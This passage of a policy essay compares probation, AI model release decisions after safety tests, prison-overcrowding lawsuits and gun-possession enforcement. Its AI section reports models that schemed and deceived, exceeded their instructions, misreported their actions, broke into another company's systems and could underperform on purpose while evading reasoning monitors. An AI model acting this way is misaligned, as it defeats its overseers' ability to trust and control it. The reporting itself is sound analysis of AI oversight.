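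The 40% drop probably overstates the Act's effect on the prison population. A lot besides the Act could have changed in 22 years, and the figure covers only new felonies, so it leaves out people who got probation and later went to prison for violating it. Still, the drop is large, and a real alternative to prison should reduce this number.

Other states have tried to send fewer people to prison for supervision violations. Georgia introduced graduated penalties, so a missed appointment need not lead to prison, and later let people who complied finish probation early. Its prison admissions for supervision violations fell by 44% between 2018 and 2023, according to the CSG Justice Center. Oklahoma reduced some low-level felonies to misdemeanours and made probation less demanding, and its admissions for probation violations fell by 59%. The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret, because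 prison admissions of all kinds dropped in many states and never recovered in some.

Cohen thought alternatives would reliably reduce incarceration only if governments also closed institutions, as Massachusetts did with its juvenile reformatories. A new programme could still draw in teenagers whom the police would once have sent home, but there would be no reformatory to send them to if they failed.

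## What happened to frontier AI models after safety tests

As with probation, whether a restricted release of an AI model widens or narrows its use depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the public record for 2025 and 2026, safety tests led a developer to cancel one frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. More often, after a worrying result, developers delayed a model for weeks or months and then released it with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

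### What the frameworks require

Developers decide in advance how to respond to bad results and publish the rules as safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

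Before a release, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an attacker could get out of it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reviews a second report, on the safeguards. It can then recommend release or ask for more testing, stronger safeguards, or a different kind of release. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

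The committee's list of options does not include abandoning the model. OpenAI also notes in the framework that reducing risk generally does not require reducing a model's abilities. It accepts limiting use of the model to trusted people as one safeguard, so staged access can meet the rules.

The rules are stricter at the Critical level, where safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before building one. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer, and judges that the change does not meaningfully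 increase the overall risk.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. The company now publishes regular risk reports and commits to delaying development mainly if it both leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

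The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for large-scale manipulation. Once a model reaches one of these levels, an internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before the model's general release.

As written, OpenAI's rule is the strictest of the three because it can stop development as well as release. But none of the frameworks lists an ability so dangerous that the developer must withhold the model no matter how good its safeguards are.

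Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) points out that the Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment. The EU AI Act, however, requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the European rules and California's transparency law. Developers still write their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them.

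### Eight release decisions

The table covers the main public cases. The last column is a judgment based on how each developer released its earlier models and what it had announced.

| Model | Date | Outcome | Who decided | Probable course without the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Released with safeguards | Anthropic | Same release, weaker filters |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July–August 2025 | Delayed, then released | OpenAI | Release in July |
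| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Narrowed to selected partners | Anthropic | General release in spring |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Released with safeguards, later suspended | Anthropic, then the US government | Earlier release, weaker filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 | Delayed, then released with safeguards | OpenAI | Release some weeks earlier |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Blocked | OpenAI | Release in October |
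| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Released with safeguards | OpenAI | Similar release, weaker filters |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | From November 2026 | Delayed | Anthropic | Release when ready |

An outside body made only one of these decisions. After Fable 5 came out, the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to it and to its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval. The government can therefore stop a model that its developer considers fit for sale. It could probably have used export controls in the other cases too, although proposed laws would give it a clearer power to block models.

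Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to ask developers to restrict or withdraw models in the EU, and to fine those that refuse. Few governments are well prepared to do anything similar. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed.

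### The 2025 cases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It added filters against a narrow range of weapons requests and made the model harder to steal.

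An outside tester, Apollo Research, advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Apollo had no power to block the release. Anthropic would almost certainly have released the model even without the tests, so the tests mainly affected the terms of the release.

That summer, OpenAI was preparing to release a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Filters on OpenAI's servers cannot protect downloaded copies, and the company cannot recall them. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* reports that chief executive Sam Altman gave this as a reason for more testing when he postponed the release for a second time. OpenAI released the model in early August.

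### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Under the defensive programme, Project Glasswing, partners used the model to find flaws in their own code and fix them before attackers had similar tools. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

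WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic's initial statement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class at scale. Anthropic therefore intended from the start for staged access to lead to a wider release, though of a different model.

Access widened quickly. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was giving access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for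 general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

Perhaps Anthropic's engineers were close to finishing on June 2 and the announcement was cautious. Anthropic was also under commercial pressure. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. Neither point shows whether the safeguards were good enough, but a company that judges its own safeguards has a strong reason to find them adequate.

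The filters mainly restrict work in security and biology, while the abilities that most businesses would pay for are on general sale. In the current generation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores for its cybersecurity and protein-design tests.

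Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the restricted abilities through verification programmes. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. If it admits close to that many, staged access will have become a large market that customers must pass a check to enter.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt. In July 2026, during a safety evaluation of other OpenAI models, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its systems more secure.

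On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework and added monitoring that used about 20% more computing power. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

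OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. In the same document, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

The release began two days later, less than four weeks after the August warning. Selected organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. By November 5, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security work that its *Safety* news page lists as a product.

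The promise to halt had some effect. OpenAI delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28, when new security requirements were in place, and kept some smaller runs on hold after that. But smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls, and the framework's highest danger rating delayed the product by only weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than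 its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported its actions.

These tests concerned how the model tends to behave. GPT-6 Astra went on sale despite crossing the highest threshold for dangerous ability, while its successor failed because OpenAI could not trust it to follow instructions. The difference makes some sense, because a developer can put filters around a model that can break into a network, but it is harder to add a filter that makes a model report its work honestly. A model that can't be trusted in this way is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held the successor back for commercial reasons even without a safety team.

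The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra blocked an upgrade but probably did little to reduce use of OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers who would have used GPT-6.1 could use one of those models instead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so they waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a better model.

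OpenAI has continued to tighten its procedures. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes reviews a model must pass before staff can use it and again before customers can.

On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the safeguards, had nobody defending the network, and by mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. By then customers were already using them, and the institute has no legal power to stop a release.

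Anthropic announced the widest restriction in the table on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause could last a long time, but Anthropic can end it by building better filters, without making the models less capable. Anthropic also decides when the filters are good enough.

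### How much a good result can justify

Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. The strength of that evidence depends on how common the harm would be.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 dangerous prompts or only 1 in 2,000. The tester tries 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, and gets no harmful answers. The odds that the model is the more dangerous kind then change by this factor:

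(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

If the tester initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is the more dangerous kind only from 50% to about 44%. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to about 7%. Even a test with 100,000 prompts helps little with the rarest harms, because a clean result cannot halve the odds if the more dangerous model would fail less than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

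This makes some of the evidence for Astra much better than the rest. When OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. A fault that common would be hard to miss, so its absence in Astra is informative. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. The other safeguards still have to catch the remaining 8.5%, and one determined attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

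Tests can also mislead if a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that when testers told Astra to do this, it could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests.

A failed safety test can be a good reason to block a model. But developers need passed tests to justify their releases, even though a pass is weak evidence that rare catastrophes will not happen.

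### Models that nobody hears about

The record leaves out any model that a developer quietly abandoned. OpenAI confirmed the fate of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and the public first learned of Mythos through a data leak. Since two of the most important cases emerged this way, there are probably others that never became public. A developer can also drop a bad version during training, before it has a name or a release date.

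What happens to models after safety tests will get harder to track as developers test earlier, because a run stopped partway through training may leave no public record. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error.

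The table also leaves out routine releases, in which a model passes its tests and goes on sale on time. Most releases are like this, but their tests are rarely written about, and including them would make testing look less restrictive. The reasons companies give are also hard to check, because "more safety testing" sounds better than "the model was not ready". The table can therefore show what tends to follow a publicly known bad result, but not what share of all models safety tests have stopped.

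### Did safeguards replace wider release or make it possible?

If nobody had tested these models, the developers would very likely have released them sooner and with weaker filters. Both companies had made earlier models generally available and were preparing to sell shares. Compared with that outcome, testing reduced use slightly. OpenAI's customers lost some weeks of access to GPT-6 Astra and a planned upgrade in October. Most of Anthropic's customers waited about two months for a Mythos-class model and used older models in the meantime.

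Given the same test results but no filters or staged access, Anthropic would probably have kept Mythos Preview inside the company in April 2026, since it thought the model too dangerous for general release. If so, the 50 partners and the 150 that followed gained access because of staged access, and everyone else gained it because of Fable's filters.

But without the safeguards, Anthropic would probably not have delayed general release for long. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. The safeguards probably brought general release forward by some months, and most of those users would have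 gained access eventually.

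## Court orders against overcrowding and the building of prisons

AI developers who got a worrying test result usually added safeguards and released the model anyway. American states that lost lawsuits over crowded prisons had a similar choice between holding fewer prisoners and adding cells. The prisoners' lawyers generally hoped for fewer prisoners. If states instead built more cells and then filled them, the lawsuits increased the number of people in prison.

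Until the 1960s, judges almost always refused to hear complaints about prison conditions. In the 1970s, federal judges began ruling that entire state prison systems violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. In *Another Look at the Judicial Power of the Purse*, Fliter (1996) counted 44 states that were under a court order or negotiated settlement at some point between 1968 and 1990.

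### Why officials might prefer to build

Crowding is a ratio:

crowding = prisoners ÷ capacity × 100

A state with 12,000 prisoners and room for 10,000 has a crowding ratio of 120 percent. It can reduce the ratio to 100 percent by releasing 2,000 people, by admitting fewer until the population falls to 10,000, or by building 2,000 places. Officials can also reach 100 percent by reclassifying 2,000 single cells as double cells, which changes neither the number of prisoners nor the amount of space.

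*If You Build It, They Will Fill It* (Guetzkow and Schoon, 2015) explains the choice with a theory called the endogeneity of law, which holds that the organizations a law regulates help decide what it means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues developed the theory from employment law. When the United States banned job discrimination in the 1960s, it was unclear what employers had to do to comply. Personnel departments recommended grievance procedures and diversity training, which offered some protection against lawsuits and made personnel departments more important. Judges came to accept these measures as compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

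The Constitution doesn't set a minimum cell size. Judges took their standards from the corrections profession, especially a recommendation of 60 square feet per prisoner. Similarly, AI developers write the thresholds that trigger their own safety rules. Judges left states to work out how to meet those standards.

Prison officials were the defendants in these cases, but they had a lot to gain from losing because a court order helped them get money from the legislature. Politicians disliked spending on prisoners but disliked releasing them even more, and they could present a new prison as a way to lock up more criminals. The local prosecutors and judges who sent people to prison mostly did not have to worry about the cost. Guetzkow and Schoon therefore expected court orders to lead to more prison building, but not to reduce admissions, increase releases or relieve crowding for long.

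### Florida, 1972 to 1993

*Mass Incarceration and the Paradox of Prison Conditions Litigation* (Schoenfeld, 2010) follows one case from beginning to end, using court files and 54 interviews. Florida prisoners sued in February 1972. They wanted the court to close the prisons to new inmates and reduce the number already inside, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Costello v. Wainwright*. Their lawyer, Tobias Simon, a civil rights veteran, hoped the state would release nonviolent offenders and send fewer people to prison. But his complaint listed three acceptable remedies, including enough money and facilities for an ever-growing number of prisoners.

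The defendant was Louie Wainwright, the prison chief who had opposed life without parole that same year. He welcomed the lawsuit as a way to pressure legislators. The judge at first refused to issue an order because Wainwright had already closed the prisons to new inmates, as Shitama (2013) recounts in *A Pioneer in Prison Reform*.

In 1975 Judge Charles Scott ordered Florida to bring its prison population down to "normal capacity". He took the term from a consultants' report but left out the report's proposals for sending fewer people to prison. He also made Wainwright mainly responsible for complying, although Wainwright had no power over sentencing or parole. The state's appeal took two years, and in 1980 the two sides settled, with Florida agreeing to keep its prison population below "design capacity" plus a third.

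Simon told the court he hoped "we will see the last of the new prisons built in this state". He reasoned that legislators would finally have to face the cost of imprisonment, and for several years they resisted paying for more. The prison department put up wooden housing that let it count another 1,640 bed spaces, but a warden later said no prisoners lived there. The 1983 reforms ended parole, set an official goal of lowering the incarceration rate, and included a rule that shortened sentences when the prisons were nearly full.

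Prison officials could use that rule to pressure legislators, because the department would have to release people early if the legislature didn't pay for more beds. A former deputy director told Schoenfeld that the settlement "gave us the hammer we needed to go to the legislature".

The threat worked much better after 1986. Prison admissions rose by a third in a single year, and drug crimes accounted for nearly half of the increase. A new judge was monitoring the prisons closely and losing patience. The new Republican governor, Bob Martinez, wanted to build more prisons, and his office sent legislators lists of prisoners who would be released in their districts if they refused. Between 1987 and 1991 the legislature funded 27,087 beds, six times as many as in the previous five years.

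Schoenfeld argues that this building made later building easier. Florida's prison department developed a cheap design that prisoners and staff could build. Rural counties offered free land because they wanted the jobs, and legislators found that voters did not punish them for the expense. In 1994 the legislature funded another 14,000 beds to end early release, and in 1995 it required future prisoners to serve 85% of their sentences. Florida had fewer than 20,000 state prisoners in 1980, 50,000 when the case closed in 1993, and about 100,000 in 2008.

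It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuit caused. Twelve years passed between Scott's order and the building programme, which began just as admissions jumped. Guetzkow and Schoon think legislators might well have built the prisons anyway, given the drug war and the politics of the time.

The order also led to early releases. By the early 1990s Florida's prisoners were serving less than 35% of their sentences on average, and the state could have held many of them longer if it had been free to crowd its prisons. The lawsuit therefore shortened prison stays at first, but later helped secure funding for more cells. The state kept these cells after the early releases ended in the 1990s, which made longer stays possible.

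### Eighty lawsuits

To find out what usually happened, Guetzkow and Schoon collected 80 federal overcrowding cases filed in 41 states. Prisoners won some relief in 70 of them, through a court decision or a settlement. The study covers 49 states from 1971 to 1996, leaving out Nebraska because its legislature is nonpartisan and the analysis controls for party strength. It compares year-to-year changes, which removes lasting differences between states, and allows for national trends. It stops in 1996 because Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act that year, which reduced the number of court orders in force, as Schlanger (2006) found in *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time*.

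After prisoners won relief, state spending on prison construction and other capital costs rose by $1.35 per resident in the first year and by another $1.88 in the second. The total increase of $3.23 is large compared with the states' average of $7.71 per resident a year. Admissions and releases did not change significantly.

Crowding fell slightly in the year of a court action, but the improvement did not last. It came entirely from increases in the prisons' stated capacity. These increases were unrelated to spending, so officials had probably just reclassified some cells.

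These results fit the theory well, but the evidence on crowding begins in 1982, so it doesn't cover the 1970s, when courts decided some of the biggest cases. The spending effect was also smaller after 1982, at $1.55 per resident, and appeared only in the second year.

### Did states fill the new cells?

The title of Guetzkow and Schoon's paper claims more than its figures support. Over the full period, an extra dollar of capital spending per resident was followed four years later by 0.19 more prisoners per 100,000 residents. Multiplying this by the spending increase gives the effect of one court action:

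3.23 × 0.19 ≈ 0.6 prisoners per 100,000 residents

Guetzkow and Schoon call the effect of court actions on the imprisonment rate "a drop in the bucket". The rate grew by an average of 11 per 100,000 every year, or about 275 over 25 years. The most common numbers of court actions were zero and three, and three would have added about 1.8 prisoners per 100,000 over that period, less than 1% of the growth.

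They also looked for a direct effect on imprisonment, apart from spending, and found no significant effect over the full period. For 1982 to 1996 alone, each court action was followed by an increase of 2.7 prisoners per 100,000, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to nearly 6.

This estimate is weaker still because Guetzkow and Schoon tried several delays between a court action and its effect, and reported the versions with the most significant results and the best fit. If lawsuits had no effect and they had tried five delays with independent results, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 10% level would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The four-year delay for spending is easier to defend, because prisons take three to five years to build.

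Even if the 2.7 figure is right, three court actions after 1982 would explain only about 5% of the growth in those years. Guetzkow and Schoon reply that their method misses slower political effects, such as Florida's legislators learning that prison building was popular. Such effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and other states' legislators may have learned the same thing without a lawsuit.

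### The dozen statewide cases

Two other studies suggest the opposite. Both looked only at the 12 states where a court order covered the whole prison system, so officials could not comply by moving prisoners between prisons.

The economist Steven Levitt used overcrowding lawsuits to study whether prison reduces crime, because he needed something that changed the number of prisoners without affecting crime in any other way. In *The Effect of Prison Population Size on Crime Rates*, Levitt (1995) found that the lawsuits reduced prison populations, and that each one-prisoner reduction led to about 15 more crimes a year. In a later summary, NBER's *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System*, he counted 13 states where such lawsuits had reached a final decision, and reported that their prison populations fell by 14.3% relative to the nation in the three years after that decision.

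Using data from 1951 to 2006, Boylan and Mocan (2014) found in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* that federal court orders reduced prisoners per resident by 12% and prison deaths by 20%. They found no sign that states had simply moved prisoners to local jails. States also spent far more on building, with capital spending per prisoner up by about 200%. New cells can replace bad ones or give prisoners more space, so a state can build a lot and still imprison fewer people.

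The orders also raised the cost per prisoner of running a prison by about 27%. This gave states a reason to imprison fewer people, which is roughly what Simon had hoped for in Florida. But states found the money elsewhere, and their spending on cash welfare fell by about 22%.

The 12% result is fragile too. It comes entirely from the period before 1980, and so mostly from seven states that came under court order in the 1970s. From 1980 on, the estimated effect on imprisonment is almost zero, and the effect on building is no longer statistically significant. The effect on imprisonment also lost statistical significance when Boylan and Mocan used Levitt's dates for the court decisions instead of their own.

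| Study | Lawsuits | Years | Effect on building | Effect on imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | 12 statewide cases | 1972–1993 | Not studied | Slower growth for two or three years |
| Boylan and Mocan | 12 statewide cases | 1951–2006 | Large increase before 1980, none clear afterwards | 12% lower before 1980, no change afterwards |
| Guetzkow and Schoon | 80 cases in 41 states | 1971–1996 | $3.23 more per resident over two years | 0.6 per 100,000 higher through spending, perhaps 2.7 higher directly after 1982 |

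### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of lawsuit studied. Statewide cases make up only about 15% of Guetzkow and Schoon's sample. In the other cases, a state could obey the court by moving prisoners elsewhere, so it was under less pressure to hold fewer people overall. Separate results for the statewide cases would have been the most useful check on this explanation, but Guetzkow and Schoon do not report them.

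The findings also come from different periods, so they could both be right. Boylan and Mocan found the reduction in the 1970s, while Guetzkow and Schoon found a direct increase only after 1982. In the 1970s many experts still expected prisons to shrink, and judges were ordering sweeping changes. By the late 1980s judges had become more cautious and politicians were competing to look tough on crime.

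Guetzkow and Schoon object that the other studies did not control for crowding. Crowding might both attract lawsuits and push states to build prisons or release people, which would make it look as if the lawsuits had caused the changes. The objection is fair in principle, but adding crowding to their own analysis made little difference. Their results changed because the crowding data start in 1982, which forced them to drop the earlier years. Without crowding data for the 1970s, nobody can tell whether the control would have mattered then.

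The comparisons on both sides also have problems. Boylan and Mocan compare 12 states with all the others, but by Fliter's count most of the others were also under some court order. If those narrower orders increased imprisonment, some of the 12% gap reflects growth in the comparison states. Guetzkow and Schoon count each new ruling in a long case as a separate action. A state that keeps adding prisoners is more likely to return to court, so rising imprisonment could be causing the court actions.

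Boylan (2025), in *How Court Mitigation of Jail Overcrowding Affects Homicides*, found that overcrowding orders issued between 1970 and 1988 cut local jail populations by 21%. This supports the view that court orders can reduce the number of people locked up, but jails may be easier to shrink than prisons because most people stay for a short time and the numbers fall soon after admissions do.

The studies agree more about how court orders affected prison building than about how they affected imprisonment. The orders probably led states to build prisons, but there is little evidence that this building made the prison boom much larger, and the early statewide orders may have slowed the boom.

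The effect of a court order against overcrowding seems to depend largely on whether the state is willing to pay for new prisons when the court will no longer wait. Florida was willing in 1987. California's legislators responded to court orders by passing a bill for new prison facilities but did not fund them. In 2011 the Supreme Court ordered the state to reduce its prison population by 46,000.

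## Gun control enforced through imprisonment

The lawyers who sued over crowded prisons were trying to limit the penal system. Supporters of gun control are trying to limit guns, but they rely on police and prisons to do it, so the penal system can grow even if their laws work exactly as intended. (The use of AI grows in a similar way when a developer has one model monitor another.)

James Forman Jr., a Yale law professor, thinks many people who favour gun control and oppose mass incarceration have missed the connection between the two. In The Marshall Project's *The War on Gun Violence Has Failed* (2023), an investigation of gun arrests in Chicago, he says that "this particular form of gun control", arresting people for having a gun illegally, helps to sustain mass incarceration. Governments can also control guns by regulating how people buy them, so it matters how much imprisonment comes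 from possession laws and who wanted those laws.

### The ban on possession

For most of American history, Congress left gun crime to the states. Beck's *The Federal War on Guns* describes how this changed. Between the world wars, Congress barred fugitives and violent offenders from shipping or receiving guns. In 1968, after several assassinations, it banned a much larger group from possessing guns, including many people with no record of violence.

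The main federal ban is now section 922(g) of the criminal code, often called the felon-in-possession law. *Firearms Carceralism* (Charles, 2024) cites an estimate that 6% of Americans, and a third of Black men, had a felony conviction in 2010. Any of them could get up to 15 years in federal prison for keeping a gun at home, unless they had regained their gun rights.

A second law sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for people who break the ban after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. William Wooden burgled ten storage units in one night in 1997, and police later found guns in his home. Sentencing guidelines recommended about two years for the guns, but the lower courts counted each unit as a separate crime and sentenced him to almost 16 years. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the burglaries happened on a single occasion.

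### Section 924(c)

The 1968 law also created the first federal mandatory minimum sentence for gun crime. Section 924(c) makes it a separate offence to use or carry a gun during certain other crimes, and judges must add its sentence to the one for the other crime. The added sentence was originally at least one year for a first offence and five for a second. Charles found little record of what Congress hoped to achieve, because the House passed the provision on the day a member introduced it.

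Congress then made it much harsher. By 1988 a first conviction added five years and each "second or subsequent conviction" added 20. Thomas Deal robbed banks six times in Houston in 1990, carrying a gun each time but never firing it. He argued that a single trial could produce only a first conviction, so he should get five years for each robbery. The government counted the other five robberies as subsequent convictions:

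5 + (5 × 20) = 105 years, instead of 6 × 5 = 30 years

In *Deal v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled for the government, 6–3. At the time, the average state sentence for murder was about 32 years. After Congress raised the 20-year term to 25, the same method helped produce a 161-year sentence for Wendell Rivera-Ruperto, who had no criminal record and had harmed no identifiable victim.

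The Court was more sympathetic in *Dean v. United States* (2017). Levon Dean faced 30 extra years for two robberies in which his brother hit the victims with a gun. The Court ruled unanimously that a judge could give a shorter sentence for the robberies themselves because of those 30 years. This helped Dean only a little, because the 30 years remained and the guidelines recommended only seven to nine years for the robberies.

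Congress changed the counting rule in the First Step Act of 2018. The higher penalty now applies only if the person committed the new offence after an earlier conviction became final. The table shows the minimum extra prison time for someone who carries a gun without showing or firing it. The first three rows come from Jouet's *Guns, Mass Incarceration, and Bipartisan Reform*, and the last applies the same rule to a case like Deal's.

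| Convictions in one case | Minimum before the 2018 Act | Minimum after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 30 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 55 years | 15 years |
| 6 | 130 years | 30 years |

The change was not retroactive. Deal's release date is in September 2091, when he would be 144.

Section 924(c) also affects people who are never convicted under it. In 2016, about half of the defendants charged under it pleaded guilty to something else, and prosecutors dropped the 924(c) charge. The threat of extra years probably persuaded some of them to accept longer sentences for other crimes, and those sentences would not appear in official figures as gun sentences.

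### Federal convictions today

Beck argues that federal gun convictions have risen since the early 1990s mainly because presidents and their prosecutors chose to use federal gun laws more. In 1991 the Justice Department began a national programme, Project Triggerlock, to prosecute street crime involving guns in federal court. Federal firearms prosecutions rose by 61% between 1989 and 1998, and by 73% between 2000 and 2005.

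In the 2025 fiscal year, federal courts convicted 7,245 people under section 922(g), according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *18 U.S.C. § 922(g) Firearms Offenses*. Of these, 89% were barred from having a gun because of an earlier felony. The average sentence was six years, up from five in 2021. Convictions fell slightly over that period, but judges imposed about 17% more prison time in total because sentences were longer.

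Another 2,384 convictions came under section 924(c), although some people appear in both counts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *18 U.S.C. § 924(c) Firearms Offenses* reports an average sentence of 149 months, or more than 12 years, including time for other crimes. Almost nine in ten of these people also had another conviction, usually for drug trafficking or robbery. Section 924(c) therefore mostly keeps people in prison longer, while section 922(g) also sends people to prison who might otherwise be free. Terms like Deal's are now rare, and fewer than 1% of people convicted under section 924(c) in 2025 faced a minimum gun sentence of 25 years or more.

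### Chicago

State courts handle most gun cases. In Illinois, a person needs one licence to own a gun and another to carry it in public. Getting both can cost more than $300 and take several months. Carrying without them is usually a felony, and a conviction can mean a year or more in prison.

The Marshall Project counted more than 38,000 arrests for illegal gun possession in Chicago from 2010 to 2022, and the yearly number doubled over that time. Black people made up less than a third of the city's population but more than eight in ten of those arrested. In police reports from two holiday weekends in 2022, the reporters found about 140 cases in which possession was the most serious charge. More than 70% of those cases began with a traffic violation. In a third of the stops, the person had a licence to own the gun but not to carry it.

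The Chicago Reporter's *Chicago's 'gun crackdown' targets people seeking safety* gives a newer count of more than 47,500 arrests on common possession charges from 2014 to 2024. About 81% were of Black people. The two counts seem to use different definitions of possession arrests, so comparing them would not show how much arrests have risen since 2022. But total arrests in Chicago fell by about half over the same period, so gun possession has become a larger part of police work.

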